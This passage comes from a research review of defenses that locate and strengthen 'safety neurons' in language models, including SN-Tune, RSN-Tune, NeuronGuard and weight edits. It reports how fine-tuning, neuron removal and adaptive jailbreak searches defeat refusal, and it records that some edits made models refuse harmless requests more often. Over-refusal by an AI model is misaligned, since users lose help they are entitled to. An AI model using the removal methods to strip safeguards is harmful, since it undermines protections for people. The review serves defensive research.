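SN-Tune took two to four minutes, compared with 23 to 43 for circuit breakers, and didn't reduce accuracy on general knowledge, science or arithmetic. Those tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, so they don't measure whether the models had started to refuse too much. The method is also sensitive to the amount of training. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base Llama-2 for ten passes through the data instead of one, its harmful score and its accuracy both dropped to zero.

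These results show that training a small part of a model can be enough to make it refuse, but not that it has to be this particular part, because Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with training an equal number of other rows.

Little of the protection remained after further fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, then measured the attack success rate on harmful requests again.

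| Model | Before any extra training | After GSM8K, untreated | After GSM8K, SN-Tune first | After GSM8K, RSN-Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 41.0 |

SN-Tune had made Mistral refuse every plain harmful request, yet after the arithmetic training it failed to refuse 72% of them.

Zhao and colleagues blame the overlap between safety neurons and the "foundation neurons" that a model needs for any text. Training on arithmetic changes the foundation neurons, including any that are also safety neurons. RSN-Tune, the last column of the table, therefore trains only the safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons. It preserved safety clearly better, and the models learned arithmetic about as well as they did without RSN-Tune (26.2% accuracy against 26.5% for Llama-2). But Llama-2, which had initially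 refused all the harmful requests, still complied with a quarter of them after the arithmetic training.

*NeST* assumes that later training will damage safety behavior and aims to repair it with little compute. It sorts safety neurons into clusters and applies the same update to every neuron in a cluster. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. After training, the updates become part of the ordinary weights, so the edited model takes no extra compute to run. The developer can reuse the list of neurons and clusters to strengthen fine-tuned versions of the same base model. This only helps if the same neurons still matter after fine-tuning, and Li and Kim's results suggest that some of them change roles.

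### Spreading refusal over more neurons

A different response is to make refusal depend on more of the network. SafeNeuron, which Wang, Liang and colleagues published in February 2026, freezes a model's safety neurons during DPO so that the training has to build refusal out of other neurons, which would then serve as backups. Wei and colleagues had frozen such weights for a different reason, to preserve what the model had already learned.

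Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, object that SafeNeuron picks its neurons only once, at the start. As the weights change, refusal may come to depend on other neurons, leaving the frozen set out of date. Their method repeats the search at regular intervals throughout fine-tuning. Each time, it trains a classifier in each layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and selects the neurons with the largest weights in the classifier. It then silences those neurons and trains the model to refuse without them. A silenced neuron can't learn, so other neurons have to take over its role in refusal. Once they do, the next search tends to select them, and the training moves on to others. A further term in the loss keeps the model's output similar whether or not the selected neurons are silenced.

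The model has to learn its new task at the same time, and the task and safety updates often change the weights in opposite directions. When that happens, the method removes the conflicting part of one update. For example, if the task update is (2, −1) and the safety update is (0, 1), the second numbers conflict. Removing the conflict from the task update leaves (2, 0), and adding the safety update gives (2, 1), which makes progress on both goals. The method chooses at random which update to correct, so that it doesn't always correct the same one.

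Gao and colleagues tested three models against six kinds of attack, including silencing safety neurons, and reported attack success rates near zero with little loss of accuracy on the new task. Some of the attacks were designed by people who knew how the defense worked.

The classifiers find neurons that predict whether a request is harmful, but Chen and colleagues' results with random neurons suggest that these need not be the neurons that produce the refusal. The benefit may therefore come from training the model to refuse while some neurons are missing, whichever ones they are. The developer applies the defense during its own fine-tuning, and it is meant to protect the finished model from jailbreaks and from silencing of its neurons. It doesn't address Wei and colleagues' concern about someone else training the model further.

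*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind of training meant to make refusal more robust. The team tested it with Wei and colleagues' procedure for finding and removing safety neurons. Removing them lowered accuracy on harmless tasks much more in the newly trained models than in the original ones, so anyone who removed the refusals this way would be left with a less useful model. Wei and colleagues had recommended this kind of protection in 2024, when they proposed making safety hard to separate from usefulness.

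RSN-Tune depends on the opposite idea. Zhao and colleagues think fine-tuning damages safety because safety and general abilities share neurons, and they got better results by keeping the two apart. Both ideas could be right, since they concern different threats. Sharing neurons makes it harder to remove safety on purpose without damaging the model's usefulness, but it also exposes safety to every later change to the model's abilities. If so, a developer may have to choose which threat to defend against. No study has yet measured this trade-off by removing a model's safety neurons and, separately, fine-tuning the same model on harmless data.

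### Editing weights without training

Two other defenses from 2026 change the weights directly. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, address the problem that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages such as Bengali than in English. They identify MLP neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, then calculate a change to those neurons' input weights that makes a harmful request in Bengali activate them as the same request in English would. The change Δ minimizes

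‖X_harm Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_safe Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X_harm and X_safe are the inputs that reach the neurons on harmful and harmless requests, and D is the gap between the neurons' current values and their values in English. The first term closes the gap, the second penalizes any effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the weight change Δ small. Suppose a harmful request produces the input (1, 1), a harmless one produces (1, 0), and a neuron's value on the harmful request is too low by 1. Adding (0, 1) to the neuron's weights raises its value by 1 on the harmful request without changing it on the harmless one. The problem has an exact solution even when the complexity of Δ is also limited, so no training is needed.

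The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests, before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit improved safety in almost every case, but answers in Hebrew became slightly less safe in both Llama models, and answers in Bengali remained far less safe than those in English. The edit did little damage to multilingual general knowledge. The largest drop among these four models was from 47.2% to 44.9%, in Qwen2.5-3B. An existing method that trains on preferences in several languages reduced unsafe answers more than the edit did in all the Qwen models, and using both together usually worked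 best.

Liang and colleagues also tried the edit on neurons that another team's method selected with probes. In Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered the overall share of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 14.9%, compared with 17.5% for the neurons they chose themselves. They take this as a sign that the edit doesn't depend on one way of finding neurons. It also means that their own search for safety neurons added little, and without a test on random neurons, it's unclear how much the choice of neurons matters. Their main experiments don't include fine-tuning the edited models.

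*From Detection to Refusal* strengthens the attention heads and safety neurons that its team believes detect harmful words and pass on the signal, as well as the heads that turn the signal into a refusal. It doubles the output weights of the selected heads and multiplies those of the selected neurons by 1.5, using whichever combination worked best for each model.

The team tested six models with an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, and reran the search on each edited model so that the attack could adapt to the edit. The edits raised the average share of safe answers from 43.2% to about 70%. Accuracy on four standard tests dropped by about two points on average, with some larger losses, such as Qwen2.5's fall from 79.2% to 71.6% on a test of physical common sense. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4. Five of the six models also refused more harmless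 requests that look dangerous, with Mistral's refusal rate on these requests rising from 31.6% to 48.3%.

The neurons' contribution varied between models. The results below show the share of answers that were safe when the attack was not adapted to the edit.

| Strengthened components | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 55% | 72% |
| Safety neurons | 88% | 70% | 96% |
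| Both kinds of head | 56% | 87% | 99% |
| Neurons and heads | 89% | 95% | 97% |

In Qwen2.5 the neurons accounted for nearly all of the effect, while in Llama-2 the attention heads contributed more. Under a stronger attack, Llama-3 gave safe answers 89% of the time when only the heads were strengthened, but 27% when the neurons were strengthened too. A component that helps when strengthened alone can evidently do harm in combination, so finding the right components isn't enough to determine how to adjust them.

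The team says the effect of later fine-tuning is an open question, because it identified the components at one moment and didn't study how they change with further training. Wei and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for pessimism, because scaling up a few components, like freezing them, leaves the rest of the model free to change.

### Whether knowing the location helps

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* raised a more general doubt in 2023. Researchers often confirm that they have located something in a network by editing that place and checking that the behavior changes. The paper notes that this check does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the behavior can be changed without editing that place, or whether another place would have been better to edit. For facts, as described earlier, edits worked hardly any better where the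 evidence for the location was stronger.

Those experiments compared whole layers and concerned facts, so the result might not apply to refusal or to units smaller than a layer. Eswar and colleagues found that making a model refuse more depends a great deal on which rows are chosen within a layer. But they found that two selection methods could each produce refusals even though they chose mostly different rows, so the answer to the second question is probably yes for refusal.

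For defenses, the most important question is whether it matters which neurons are trained, and few studies test this. SN-Tune's success would mean less if training other rows worked equally well, and the multilingual edit did slightly better with another team's neurons. The best evidence that location helps is the comparison between SN-Tune and RSN-Tune, which use the same kind of training and differ only in which safety neurons they train. After the arithmetic training, Mistral's attack success rate was 72% with SN-Tune and 41% with RSN-Tune. Knowing which neurons the next round of training would change was more useful there than knowing which neurons are involved in safety. Which neurons change will depend on the task, and Zhao and colleagues tested only arithmetic.
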